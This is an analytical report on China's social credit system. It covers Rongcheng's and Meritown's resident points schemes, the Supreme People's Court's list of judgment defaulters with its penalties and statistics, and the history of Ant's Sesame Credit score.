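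In another village, Daxunjiangjia, the criteria were essentially whether people looked after their parents and were kind to their neighbours. This is closer to scoring character than anything in the city's rules. But villagers already know who neglects their parents, so a score gives them little new information. A board near the village centre displayed the top scorers, so the scheme worked mainly as public praise.

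First Morning Light, an estate of 5,100 families near the city hall, divided itself into blocks of 300 families, each with a management team. Its residents adopted the city's rules and, evidently out of enthusiasm, went further than the city had asked by adding penalties for illegally spreading religion, abusing or abandoning relatives, and defaming people online. Mistreanu links the religious rule to a national crackdown on religious practice at the time.

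### The move to rewards

In 2019 Rongcheng revised its rules to give more points for volunteering and for donating money or blood. It made a larger change in 2021, after the NDRC had told cities not to punish people for low scores. The new rules banned joint punishment based on a score and let residents opt out of scoring. The credit reports of those who opt out list their records without a score.

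The city also greatly shortened the list of acts. By 2022 it contained 70 ways for an individual to lose points, 49 ways to gain them, and 30 entries for blacklists. Residents no longer lose points just for missing a loan payment. They lose them only if a court or an agency has confirmed the debt and they still refuse to pay. Residents do not lose points for spreading negative information online either, but they can drop straight to a D if the authorities blacklist them for seriously disrupting order online. Only blacklisting or a criminal record now leads to that grade. Officials also removed blood donation from the list of good deeds.

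These are real improvements, but the scheme still does more than reward people. Kuo found that most public institutions in Rongcheng still wanted job applicants to have a grade above C. Under the new rules, a score below 849 means a C. The education bureau asked for at least a B when it recruited teachers in 2022, and the city did the same for community workers in 2023. The city can call the B a qualification, but an applicant rejected for a teaching job because of her points will see little difference from a punishment.

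### The Meritown study

*Trusting by Numbers* (2024), the study that the SCCEI brief summarises, examines one city's rules item by item. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas gave the city the pseudonym Meritown. Their main source was its 2019 regulation, which sets out each rule and its points. They also read 45 other local documents that mention credit, interviewed more than 100 residents and officials, and observed life in three communities between 2019 and 2022. To find out how much the scheme added to the law, they looked up each scored act in two databases of Chinese legislation.

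The regulation contains 389 rules, of which 265 deduct points and 124 add them. Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supply much of the data. Staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents can appeal against their scores online.

National or local law already punished 66 percent of the offences. Under the other 90 or so rules, residents could lose points for something the law did not penalise. The share punished by law was higher, at 83 percent, among the 71 most serious offences, which lower a person's grade at once.

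The main thing these serious offences share is that they trouble the authorities. A quarter are political, and another 15 percent involve defying authority, while moral and ethical failings make up only 10 percent. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal in China but unpopular with local officials. Critics of Suining's system had attacked a similar rule nine years earlier.

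Meritown's officials could also change the rules much faster than a legislature can change a law. During the pandemic they added a deduction of 10 points for not wearing a mask and a reward of 100 points for helping with disease control. When the city ran a campaign for civic engagement, they added more rewards for volunteers. This speed may be useful in an emergency, but it makes the score a poor record of character, because a resident's score can rise or fall when only the government's priorities have changed.

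Most of the rules apply to all residents, but many single out a trade or a place. Schoolteachers lose 20 points for working as private tutors on the side, and the head of a company that goes bankrupt can lose 50, even though an honest business can fail. Rural residents face 28 percent of the penalties and get 6 percent of the chances to earn rewards, compared with 12 percent and 48 percent for urban residents. These shares presumably refer to the rules aimed at particular groups, since 67 percent of penalties and 81 percent of rewards apply to the whole population. Either way, rural and urban residents who behave equally well don't have the same chance of a high grade.

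Government employees get the closest attention. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. They also have more ways to earn points than ordinary residents, who depend mostly on small rewards, such as 2 points for ten hours of volunteering. A resident caught once without a mask would have to volunteer for 50 hours to make up the 10 points lost.

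Liu and Rona-Tas conclude that the scheme disciplines the state's own staff as well as the public, and that simple accounts of it as a tool of authoritarian control leave this out. They also find that vague rules give local officials a lot of discretion. These findings are in some tension, because many of the officials under scrutiny also apply the vague rules to everyone else.

### How many people took part

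A scheme can only change the behaviour of people who know about it. More than four years after Rongcheng's scheme began, many residents still had not heard of it, and found out when they applied for a mortgage or a government job. Mistreanu met a man of 30 who was hurrying between counters in the city hall because he needed his score for a home loan. He called it extra work, though he thought the scheme might improve people's behaviour. The Economist (2019) also struggled to find anyone in Suqian, a city in Jiangsu, who had heard of the local points.

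MERICS found that cities had either ended the schemes that used points to steer people beyond what the law requires or made them voluntary. Few people joined, even though the schemes offered benefits and asked for little in return. By about 2021, roughly 5 percent of residents had signed up in Xiamen, 1.5 percent in Wuhu and 15 percent in Hangzhou. The low uptake makes it hard to judge what the points achieved, because people who sign up for a good-conduct score are probably better behaved, or keener on discounts, than those who don't.

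### Honesty, obedience and service

Officials say the points measure credit or integrity, but no one seems to have tested directly whether residents with higher scores are more honest. A test would compare residents' scores with how they behave when they could cheat safely, such as whether they return a lost wallet. Without such a test, the best evidence is in the scoring rules.

Honesty is hard to record because it matters most when nobody is looking. A shopkeeper who has cheated customers for years without being caught has the same 1,000 points as the honest shopkeeper next door. Their records can differ only after a complaint, an inspection and an official finding. He Junning's insistence on official documents is the best feature of Rongcheng's scheme, because it protects residents from gossip and grudges. But it also means that the score adds nothing to what officials already knew about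 a person's honesty.

Taicang municipal government's *太仓市自然人娄城信用积分管理办法(试行)* (2019) sets out trial rules for a points scheme in another Jiangsu city. Residents start with 100 points, and the acts that add or subtract points are called indicators of "moral character". The data behind these indicators are records of breaches of law, rules and trust, together with honours and commendations, which the city has relabelled as a measure of morals.

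The deductions are better described as tracking obedience to the law. Two-thirds of Meritown's offences were already illegal, and Rongcheng has moved further in this direction since 2021. Zhang Lili, a Peking University researcher who was helping to design the national system, told Mistreanu that residents had embraced Rongcheng's scheme because it basically deducts points only for breaking the law. Zhang also called its punishments precise and its rewards generous.

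This defence answers the complaint that the scores are arbitrary, but it raises the question of what they are for. Kuo notes that the scores largely duplicate the blacklists and that some observers regard them as a criminal record under another name. A list of offences is more useful than their sum. A bank wants to know whether an applicant repays debts, but a score of 960 might reflect either a court-confirmed default on a small bill or eight traffic tickets.

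Residents earn points above 1,000 for doing things that officials want done, which has little to do with honesty or obedience. A Rongcheng resident who only keeps her promises and obeys the law stays at the 1,000 points she started with. To reach a high grade, she has to win awards, donate or volunteer. Liu and Rona-Tas sorted Meritown's rewards into donations, volunteer work, work for the government, social honours and reporting problems. Much of this is admirable, and some of it is only useful to the local authorities, but none of it is evidence that a person will pay a supplier on time.

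The objection doesn't apply to every use of the scores. If a city wants to thank its volunteers with free bus travel, it needs only a record of who volunteered, not evidence that they are honest. The objection does apply when a bank gives those volunteers cheaper loans or an employer prefers them, because the bank or employer is treating public service as a sign of reliability. Someone who works two jobs and cares for a sick child may be very reliable but have no time to volunteer.

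### Earning points by donating and volunteering

In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) expect citizens to adjust their behaviour to improve a score if it is linked to benefits, opportunities or even just recognition. The designers of a points scheme want this, but it weakens the score as a measure, because what people do for points is weak evidence of what they would do without them.

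The village that gave two points for a day's work on the basketball hoop gave 30 for the donated television, so a villager would have to work 15 days to match a gift of 3,000 yuan. The richer villager may be just as generous, but the committee decided how many points money and labour would earn, and its rates favour people with money to spare. The parents with a son in Tibet got their ten points without having to do anything themselves.

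Because all points go into a single total, residents can make up for bad conduct in one part of life with good conduct in another. In Meritown, residents earn 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lose 50 for abusing a family member. On paper, a man who beats his wife can therefore restore his score by picking up litter as a volunteer. A court would consider what he did, why, and to whom, and would not treat the volunteering as compensation. The designers could forbid such trades for the gravest acts, and the rules that lower a grade directly already do this for some offences.

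The problem is worse when volunteering is compulsory. Since 2020, Meritown's public servants have had to volunteer to earn their required annual bonus points. Officials who want promotion must therefore volunteer, so their hours can no longer be used to tell who is public-spirited and who is ambitious. Giving points for blood donation is also dangerous, because a donor who needs them has a reason not to disclose an illness.

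Whatever the volunteer's motive, the litter is gone and the old people have had a visitor. This is a good argument for rewarding people for useful work, with points or otherwise. But the scheme is meant to show who can be trusted, and that depends entirely on the motive. *Metricocracy* (Liu, 2025), a talk based on fieldwork inside the social credit bureaucracy, reports that scoring meant to give the state a clearer view of its citizens instead produced opacity, distortion and disillusionment.

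The strongest evidence in favour of the points comes from Rongcheng's pedestrian crossings. Drivers there stopped for people on foot, which Mistreanu had never seen in another Chinese city. A 32-year-old local entrepreneur, who gave only his surname, Chen, said that drivers worried about losing points at first and then got used to stopping. The 2014 plan was meant to turn penalties into habits in this way. One visit cannot show how much of the effect came from the points and how much from fines and policing, but the change Chen described had taken place within six months and was visible to a stranger.

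Other residents were positive. A woman in First Morning Light said life on the estate had improved and property prices had risen. She had no worries about privacy because she trusted the government. Mu Linming, a 62-year-old retired villager, said good people could encourage bad people to be good. Nobody would talk to foreign journalists about difficult times, so these opinions may be incomplete, though there is no reason to think them insincere.

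Kuo also cites Rongcheng's official ranking as a sign of success. Since 2018 the city has come first among 383 county-level cities in the national monitoring of city credit. But that monitoring measures how well local governments carry out social credit policy, and a city can run its scoring system well without its shopkeepers becoming more honest. The crossings are better evidence, because they show a change in drivers' behaviour and not just in scores. But stopping for pedestrians is an unusually easy case. The rule is clear, the police can see who breaks it, and a driver gains only a few seconds by breaking it. Adulterated food and unpaid debts, the complaints that social credit began with, are harder in all three respects.

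## The courts' list of people who do not pay their judgments

Since October 2013 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has published the names of people and companies that defy court judgments, usually by not paying what they owe. People commonly call them *laolai*, roughly "deadbeats". This list restricts more individuals than any other part of the social credit system.

The list doesn't score debtors. They are either on it or off it, depending on what a court found in a particular case. Volunteering doesn't make up for an unpaid judgment, and a traffic ticket doesn't bring a debtor closer to being listed. The list predates the 2014 plan by some months, and the courts could run it without the rest of the system.

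### Winning a case and not getting paid

If the loser of a lawsuit doesn't pay, the winner has to ask the court for *enforcement*, in which the court looks for the loser's assets and seizes them. Chinese courts did this badly for years. Cao (2018), in China Daily's *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts*, reports that unenforced rulings were the public's top complaint after litigation. Losers complied voluntarily with only 45 percent of judgments in 2015, according to court figures in China Services Info's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters*.

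Enforcement remains a large part of the courts' work. They concluded about 10.5 million enforcement cases in 2025, or 29 percent of all their cases, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report to the national legislature (2026). Many of the winners are ordinary people rather than banks or big companies. In 2025 the courts recovered about 45.9 billion yuan in cases over matters such as unpaid wages, child support and the upkeep of elderly parents.

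Weak enforcement undermines assurance in particular. If the court can't collect the money, the woman in the earlier example has to guess at her decorator's character again.

### From judgment to removal

Suppose a furniture workshop owner named Zhou owes a timber supplier 200,000 yuan. The supplier sues and wins, but Zhou doesn't pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment.

The court orders Zhou to report his assets and runs its own search. More than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation regulator, help the courts find debtors and their assets, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026). The search shows that Zhou moved 150,000 yuan to his brother's account a week after the judgment.

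Failing to pay is not enough to put Zhou on the list. As China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains, the debtor must also have behaved dishonestly in some way. The rules of 2017, as summarised in a table published by Yinchuan's city government, give six grounds for listing a debtor who

- can comply with the judgment but refuses to;
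- obstructs enforcement, for example with forged evidence, violence or threats;
- evades enforcement through sham lawsuits, or by hiding or transferring assets;
- breaks the rules on reporting assets;
- breaks a court order that limits spending;
- refuses without good reason to carry out a settlement reached during enforcement.

Zhou's payment to his brother counts as transferring assets. The court must tell him its decision and the legal basis. It can give debtors a grace period of one to three months before listing them, but does so mainly for those in temporary difficulty. Zhou has the money, so the court adds him to the list.

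A person on the list can't buy tickets for planes or high-speed trains, or stay in star-rated hotels. They can't buy property, rent expensive offices, go on holiday or send their children to costly private schools. They can't serve as a company executive or legal representative, the person who acts for a company in law. They can still take a slow train in an ordinary seat and buy what they need for life and work. The idea behind the bans is that people should pay their debts before they buy luxuries.

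Courts impose the travel and spending bans through an order limiting consumption. They can also issue such an order against a debtor who is not on the list, which is why breaking the order is one of the grounds for listing.

The court then publishes Zhou's name and part of his identity number. China Daily's *Judicial Transparency of Chinese Courts* (2017) describes the national website, opened in November 2014, where anyone can look him up. Some courts publicise defaulters much more actively. In August 2026, courts in Jiangxi province named 132 defaulters in a notice carried by 凤凰网's *集中曝光132人！江西多地法院发布失信被执行人名单* (2026). The courts invited readers to check whether they knew anyone on the list and to press those people to repay. Other places have shown debtors' faces on large outdoor screens or before films in cinemas. In 2019, a court in Hebei province released an app with a map of defaulters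 within 500 metres of the user.

A listing usually lasts two years, or up to five in serious cases, but a debtor who pays can get off the list sooner. When Zhou pays the supplier, the court removes his name and informs Credit China, the national public website. Credit China then has three working days to take down its own entry.

Debtors who keep evading a judgment can go to prison, but few do. Courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to carry out judgments in 2025, about one for every 520 new listings. Cao describes one of them, a man surnamed Gu from Jiangsu province. Despite the ban, Gu bought plane and high-speed train tickets and made 25 trips abroad. He spent 300,000 yuan on things like upscale massage parlours and gifts to people who stream video games. His own account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his phone and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000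 yuan each. In November 2026 the courts, prosecutors and police released a set of model cases on the crime, China.com.cn (2026) reported.

### How one finding leads to many penalties

Courts can't stop people at airports themselves, so the list depends on joint punishment. The Supreme People's Court began to arrange this within months. South China Morning Post's *China’s high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs* reports a memorandum that the court signed with the national railway company and six central government departments. According to China Justice Observer, the court's most important task in running the list is to recruit more departments, banks and companies and send them names promptly.

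After a court finds that Zhou has evaded a judgment, the railway, the airlines and his bank all act on that finding without a new hearing.

Joint punishment under regulators' blacklists mostly affects licences, public contracts and government funding. Bans on buying plane tickets and other expensive goods are essentially unique to the courts' list, as the legal scholar Jeremy Daum explains in *Untrustworthy*. The main exception is that passengers who misbehave on planes or trains can lose the right to buy tickets for some months.

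Joint punishment is more certain for a debtor than for the dairy in the earlier example. Inspectors caught only one cheating dairy in four, so most escaped every penalty. Zhou can't go unnoticed, because the supplier he failed to pay has already told the court. The only uncertainty is whether the court can find his money. Hiding it makes financial sense when

*J* < (1 − *q*) × *D*

where *D* is the debt, *q* the chance that the court finds and seizes the money, and *J* the cost of the penalties that follow a listing.

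If the court has a 40 percent chance of finding the 200,000 yuan, Zhou can expect to keep 120,000 by hiding it. A fine of 20,000 would not change his mind. But being on the list also means he loses a bank loan, can't run his company in his own name, and has to visit distant customers by slow train. If these losses come to 150,000 yuan, he is better off paying. The penalties add up, so no single agency has to impose a severe one.

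On this reasoning, the list should work best on people who have moderate debts and are active in business. A farmer who never flies and has no bank loan loses little by being on it. A property developer hiding 50 million yuan from the court can expect to keep 30 million, which may be worth having to travel by slow train. The penalties can also make repayment harder, since a debtor who can't borrow or run a company may earn less.

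### What the published numbers count

Published figures for the list range from thousands to nearly 19 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to early 2014 | 55,920 | Defaulters on the list; the court had removed another 1,669 |
| October 2013 to end of 2017 | 9.59 million | Published case outcomes, so one person can appear several times |
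| October 2013 to mid-2018 | 10.59 million | People and companies ever added |
| October 2013 to 2020 | 7.51 million | Defaulters who had complied and come off the list |
| 2024 | 2.46 million on, 2.82 million off | Listings and removals in one year |
| 2025 | 2.34 million on, 2.67 million off | Listings and removals in one year |
| October 2013 to early 2026 | 18.85 million | Debtors who, by the court's account, complied under pressure |

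The figure of 7.51 million, which the court announced in 2020 as half of all the defaulters it had listed, is a running total. The total was 2.46 million in May 2018, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018), and 3.51 million some months later.

An article in The Economist gives much smaller figures of about 17,400 people blacklisted in 2019 and about 200,000 in 2025. Neither can be a total for the courts' list, which was adding millions of entries a year. The article is about Chinese company bosses, so its figures may cover a narrower group.

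The annual figures for 2025 come from 奚 (2026), in *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV. They are in "person-times", so someone listed over three judgments can count three times. The widely quoted figures for blocked travel also include repeats. By June 2019 the authorities had refused 26.82 million air tickets and 5.96 million high-speed rail tickets, but a debtor who tried ten times would account for ten refusals.

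Of these figures, only the count of 55,920 in early 2014 shows how many names were on the list at one time. The work report says only that the number fell by 5.2 percent in 2025, after its first fall in 2024. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report*, takes this to mean that the list shrank. That is probably right, because new listings fell by 4.8 percent rather than 5.2. The courts removed about 330,000 more entries than they added in 2025. If that was 5.2 percent of the list, there were about 6.3 million entries at the start of the year and 6 million at the end. This estimate is rough because it treats each entry as one person or company.

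Shao Changmao, deputy head of the court's enforcement department, called the decline a "positive signal" that enforcement and social credit were having an effect. But courts concluded nearly 16 percent more enforcement cases in the year that listings fell. More likely, courts became choosier about whom they listed, as the Supreme People's Court had told them to.

### Unwilling or unable to pay

The court changed its approach because critics had long objected that the list labels people dishonest when they just have no money. Banning someone who has nothing from luxury hotels can't make them pay 200,000 yuan. It can only make their life and their search for work harder.

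In July 2025 the court published nine model cases to teach judges to separate *shixin*, breaking faith, from *shineng*, being unable to pay. According to CCTV's report (2025), the court told judges to find out why a debtor has not paid and to avoid mechanical or crude enforcement. In one case, a man who owed compensation for a road accident had been paying until he fell into hardship. The court classed him as unable to pay, helped the two sides settle, and gave financial aid. In another, a food supply company in Anhui province could not pay at once but had a viable business. The court let it keep trading, and it repaid 9 million yuan on time.

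According to the 2026 work report, courts do not list debtors who have no assets. The principle is sound, but it is harder to apply than it seems because only one of the six grounds for listing explicitly requires that the debtor be able to comply. A penniless debtor who fails to report his assets still meets another ground, breaking the reporting rules. The reporting rule is justified, since filing requires no money and the court can't tell poverty from concealment without a report. But a debtor who is ill, confused or working in another province may fail to file without hiding anything. A debtor who stays off the list may also remain under an order that limits spending and imposes many of the same bans.

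A fairer test also makes it easier for dishonest debtors to deceive the court. A man surnamed Di told the court that he had cancer and needed to travel to Beijing and elsewhere for treatment. The court temporarily lifted his restrictions, and he used the time to gamble in Macau. Police later detained him, and he faced prosecution for evading the judgment. Such cases are a reason to check medical claims but hardly justify refusing them all.

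A debtor still owes the money even if the court accepts that they cannot pay. In many countries, personal bankruptcy solves this problem. The debtor gives up most assets, follows a repayment plan for some years, and is then freed from the remaining debt. China has long had bankruptcy for companies, but personal bankruptcy was still a local experiment when the court reported in March 2026. In Shenzhen's first personal liquidation, the debtor followed a plan approved by the creditors, and the court cancelled the rest of the debt after four years of supervision. Xiamen's rules had been in force for four months, and its courts were examining 11 cases.

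These trials are tiny compared with a list of about 6 million entries, but they matter because bankruptcy distinguishes debtors who won't pay from those who can't more carefully than a listing decision can. Debtors have to disclose their finances, creditors can object, and anyone caught hiding money can lose the protection. Without bankruptcy, a court has to make much the same judgement during an enforcement case, with far less time.

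Venture capital investors who want their money back from failed start-ups have increasingly got the founders put on the list. Some investment contracts require the founder to buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target, such as going public by a certain date. If the founder made this promise personally, the company's failure leaves the founder personally in debt. The investor can then sue and, after winning, ask the court to enforce the judgment.

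Investors reply that the founder signed the contract and that some founders hide money. That may justify the lawsuit, but it doesn't show that a particular founder can pay. A founder who put all their savings into the company can't pay, and by the court's own test doesn't belong on the list. If the court lists them anyway, they can't run another company, which is their most likely way to earn the money.

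### Families, shame and mistakes

The other objections apply even to debtors who can pay. According to Daum, Chinese lawyers hotly debate how far the travel and spending bans should go, how long they should last, and whether they are lawful. Much of the debate concerns proportionality, the principle that a penalty should suit its purpose and do no more harm than that purpose justifies.

The flight ban is easy to defend on this test. Zhou could give the supplier the money he would spend on air fares, and he can end the ban by paying. But the same ban applies whether he owes 20,000 yuan or 20 million. The court seems to accept part of this criticism, since it promised in March 2026 to refine its system of grading penalties by seriousness.

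The ban on costly private schools is harder to defend, because it falls on the debtor's child, who owes nothing. The court reasons that school fees, like air fares, could go to the creditor, and that the child can still attend a state school. This is fair when parents are choosing where a child will start school, but weaker when the child would have to leave friends and teachers halfway through a course. But in a case over unpaid wages or child support, leniency may harm another child who depends on the money owed.

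Debtors also involve their relatives. Gu used his in-laws' bank cards, and the court has complained of a company boss who made his mother, aged nearly 90, the firm's legal representative. Restrictions on a company can extend to the people who represent it, so he was presumably trying to shift them from himself to her.

Public shaming also reaches people who don't need the information. A supplier deciding whether to give Zhou credit can look him up on a searchable website, but a cinema screen shows his face to hundreds of people who will never do business with him. The screen works by embarrassing him, and it embarrasses his wife and children too. This is hard to undo, because the court can't make the neighbours forget when it deletes his entry from its database. The shaming is also unjust whenever the court was wrong that a debtor could pay, because the usual defence is that *laolai* bring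 it on themselves and can stop it by paying.

The courts make mistakes. In March 2026 the Supreme People's Court admitted that irregular enforcement happens from time to time and is fairly serious in some places. It blamed this partly on too many cases and too few staff, and began a three-year campaign to correct problems at 27 points in the process. Joint punishment makes these errors worse, because the railway and the bank don't check whether Zhou hid his money. An innocent man who shares Zhou's name, or whose payment a clerk failed to record, could lose both his train ticket and his loan.

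A listed debtor can appeal, but if the appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach every body that received the name. The three-day limit for Credit China helps, though it starts only when the website receives the court's notice. The poor data sharing described earlier stops some errors from spreading, but it can also leave an old entry in place after the court has cleared the debtor.

### Does listing make people pay?

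The court's main evidence that listing works is the 18.85 million debtors who, it says, complied under pressure. This total doesn't separate those who paid because of the list from those who would have paid anyway, and some would have, once a lawsuit had shown that the creditor was serious or they had sold a flat. An earlier total, 17.1 million by June 2025, covered debtors under spending limits as well as those on the list. It also included people who had only reached a settlement, which may mean paying less or later.

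The share of defaulters who complied is more informative. By mid-2018, 2.46 million people had complied, equal to about 23 percent of the names added since 2013. So more than four years after the list began, most of the people and companies on it had either been unable to pay or preferred the penalties. By 2020 the share had risen to half. The spread of joint punishment may have caused some of that rise, but debtors listed in earlier years had also had more time to pay.

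Counting only listed debtors may understate the list's effect, because the threat of being listed can work on people who never are. It did in several of the model cases from 2025. A heating company in the north-eastern city of Changchun and a construction firm that owed migrant workers their wages both met their obligations after the court gave them a grace period and warned that it would otherwise list them. The court chose these cases as successes, so they don't show how often the threat works.

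The rate of voluntary compliance, which measures this wider effect, rose from 45 percent of judgments in 2015 to 57 percent in 2017, while joint punishment was expanding quickly. But the courts were also getting better at finding debtors' money in those years, and a debtor who expects the court to empty his account has a good reason to pay first.

A fair test of whether listing makes debtors pay would compare similar debtors whom courts treated differently. A court with a backlog could, for example, list a randomly chosen half of its eligible debtors at once and the other half three months later, then compare how many in each group had paid before the second half was listed. The Supreme People's Court's published totals contain no such comparison.

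The list probably makes some people pay, mainly those who have money and need to travel, borrow or run a company. It is much less clear that courts need to list millions of people a year to get this effect. Voluntary compliance with civil judgments rose by another 2.7 percentage points in 2025, while the courts added fewer names and removed more than they added.

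## Sesame Credit, the score run by a company

A court can help a creditor only after someone has failed to pay. Lenders and shops want to know beforehand whom they can trust with money or goods, but in 2015 they had little information about most Chinese customers. *Ant Financial's New Credit Agency is the First of Its Kind*, an article on Alizila, the news site of the e-commerce company Alibaba, reports that the central bank's Credit Reference Center had credit records on 320 million people at the start of 2014, less than a quarter of the population. In the United States, 85 percent of consumers had credit ratings. Even by Szwajnoch's higher figure for China, most people had no record that a bank could check.

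A shop that rents goods to a customer it knows nothing about can ask for a deposit. This is the simplest form of assurance, since the shop can keep the money if the customer doesn't return the goods. But deposits tie up customers' cash, and people without spare cash can't rent.

Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, had another kind of evidence because it runs Alipay, China's largest online payment service. In January 2015 it launched Sesame Credit, or Zhima Credit in Chinese, which turns payment and shopping records into a score. Sesame could draw on data from more than 300 million registered users and 37 million small businesses on Alibaba's marketplaces, as well as on public records. Yu Wujie, its chief data scientist, said it was meant for people who might never have had a loan or a credit card but might shop online a lot, pay their utility bills on time, have a stable address and have used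 the same phone number for years. Few of these facts concern debts, but a stable address and phone number presumably help a lender find a customer.

### Five factors and a secret formula

Alipay users could choose whether to receive a score, as Citizen Lab's *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017) explains. Scores run from 350 to 950. Liu and Xu (2019), in *Sesame (Zhima) Score*, list five factors:

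- credit history, meaning how the person has paid in the past;
- contract performance, or the ability to meet obligations;
- personal characteristics, including how complete and accurate the person's details are;
- behaviour and preferences, such as shopping habits;
- social network, meaning the person's friends and what Sesame knows about them.

The factors carry different weights, but Ant keeps the formula confidential, so neither users nor outsiders can tell how much a late bill or a friend's poor record affects a score. According to Brussee's book on social credit, Sesame left out standard measures such as income and debts, and instead used things like spending power and whether people turned up for trips they had booked.

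The choice of factors also affects how users try to raise their scores. Gapper, a commentator quoted by Cristianini and Scantamburlo, observed that people improve a traditional credit score by borrowing less and showing self-control. A score like Sesame's encourages them to buy and rent through the platform and to collect highly rated friends. Alibaba profits from the extra shopping whether or not it makes anyone a better borrower.

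Users with 600 points or more could get small loans, and could check into hotels and hire cars and bicycles without a deposit, according to China Policy's *sesame credit 芝麻信用 zhīma xìnyòng*. Kapronasia's *After Nearly Two Years, China’s Digital Credit Rating Platforms Are Still Unlicensed* reports that the Bank of Beijing accepted the score as a supporting document for loans and credit cards, and that four other banks worked with Sesame on issuing cards. In 2017 qualified customers of the company's travel site could also get visas for Japan and Luxembourg more easily, according to Caixin's *Company Index*.

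Ant had wider uses in mind from the start. It suggested that landlords could check tenants' scores and employers could check applicants', and it ran a test with a dating site so that people could avoid disreputable matches. The dating test treated the score as a measure of character, although reliably paying bills may not show that someone would be a good spouse.

### Eight pilots and one shared bureau

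In January 2015 the central bank gave eight companies six months to prepare to run personal credit reporting businesses. They included Sesame; Tencent Credit, whose parent company runs the messaging app WeChat; and Qianhai Credit, an affiliate of the insurer Ping An. SHINE's *Nod for personal credit info firms* reports that the bank wanted private firms to complement its own records. The companies had permission only to prepare, although China Policy and others have described Sesame as licensed.

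More than two years later, none of the eight had a licence. Wan Cunzhi, who ran the central bank's credit reporting bureau, explained in April 2017 that each company was trying to build a closed loop around its own business, which made it hard to share data widely (Caixin, *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System*, 2017). A credit bureau is useful mainly because it pools what many lenders know. A borrower with five loans from five lenders looks safe to each of them if none can see the other four.

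Wan also saw a conflict of interest, because each of the eight belonged to a larger business. Ant, for example, lends money and benefits when people spend on Alibaba's sites, so it could gain by scoring good shoppers generously. Wan added that the companies did not fully understand the rules on collecting credit information, which could lead to errors in their reports. An insider quoted in BIIA's *Beijing’s Waning Support for Private Credit Scores* said the central bank considered none of the eight entirely suitable.

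The central bank then had the companies share a single bureau, Baihang Credit, which received a three-year licence in February 2018 and opened that May. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body, took 36 percent of the shares, and each of the eight companies took 8 percent. Liu (2018), in *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business*, reported that the eight could no longer offer personal credit reporting on their own but could continue as data service providers. According to Liu's source, Sesame would not renew its existing contracts for personal ratings.

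Tencent and Alibaba did not give Baihang the identity details and borrowing histories it wanted, even though their credit firms were shareholders, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alibaba and Tencent refuse to share loans data*. Their reluctance is understandable, since the two firms had by far the most customer data of the eight and would have been giving that advantage to a company in which they and their competitors each owned 8 percent. According to Caixin's *Ant Group Likely to Sell Stake* (2024), the scattered ownership was partly to blame for Baihang's technical problems and weak support from shareholders. Ant was then expected to sell its shares to Tencent, but FintecDaily (2026), a financial technology news site, still listed Sesame as a shareholder in September 2026.

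In 2021 the central bank accepted an application for a new credit bureau, Qiantang Credit, in which Ant and a state-backed tourism group would each own 35 percent (Euronews, 2021). Qiantang won approval in November 2024. Ant thus owns part of a licensed bureau, while Sesame itself is registered only to report on companies' credit.

The central bank has kept to a narrow idea of credit throughout. National Business Daily (2026) reported that in November 2026 the bank's deputy governor, Zou Lan, promised to punish unlicensed credit reporting and described credit information as coming from finance and being used in finance. The 2014 plan, which the bank was supposed to help carry out, used the word "credit" far more broadly.

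### From waived deposits to free breakfasts

Sesame still scores Alipay users, and some still use their score in place of a deposit. In November 2026, people with at least 650 points could subscribe to a new electric car, the Ledao L90, without paying a deposit. Subscriptions started at 2,999 yuan a month, and the first batch was 1,000 cars in six cities, according to TechWeb's *芝麻分650分可免押金订阅乐道L90* (2026).

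Suppose a shop hires out cameras worth 3,000 yuan, and one in 500 high-scoring customers fails to return one. The shop loses an average of 6 yuan per hire. If it earns more than that on each hire, it can afford to drop the deposit for these customers, which will probably attract more of them.

The newer benefits have little to do with such risks. In October 2025 Sesame started Zhima 800, a programme for people with 800 points or more. By June 2026 it included eight hotel room upgrades a year, ten late check-outs, some free restaurant meals, and membership of a luxury shopping club that other customers have to earn by spending. 亿邦动力网's *芝麻信用权益升级，800分可免费升房领霸王餐* (2026) describes the high score as a future badge of status. That September the hotel chain Atour added gold membership cards for the same group. In 财经网's *V2 亚朵携手芝麻信用、花呗，让“好信用”遇见“好服务* (2026), a piece supplied by the companies, an Ant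 manager said the company had previously used credit mostly for things like waived deposits.

A hotel that gives away breakfast wants good customers to come back, as an airline does with frequent flyers, and it takes no risk on whether the guest is reliable. Brussee had already concluded that Sesame ended up as a loyalty programme for Alibaba's services. The company's structure now fits that description too, since Ant merged the Sesame unit with its payments business in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout*. FintecDaily reports that by December Alipay and Sesame were facing a lawsuit in Shanghai over alleged abuse of market dominance, the first antitrust case against Sesame.

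### What passed between Sesame and the state

Sesame was a separate commercial product, though many foreign journalists mistook it for the state's own score. Citizen Lab called it the most popular example of how a national social credit system might someday operate. Sesame did have links with the state. The central bank had invited it into the pilot, and Ant said at the launch that it was working with public agencies to obtain more data.

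The most important link was the courts' list of judgment defaulters. In July 2015 the Supreme People's Court agreed to supply Sesame with the list, and Sesame lowered the scores of people on it. A debtor like Zhou, the workshop owner, could therefore lose his deposit waivers as well as his ability to buy plane tickets. Sesame had a commercial reason to use the list, since a court's finding that someone has evaded a debt helps a lender decide whether to lend to them. But Alibaba's shopping sites also stopped listed debtors from making some luxury purchases. That was joint punishment, because a shop that has already been paid doesn't need to predict whether the buyer will repay a debt.

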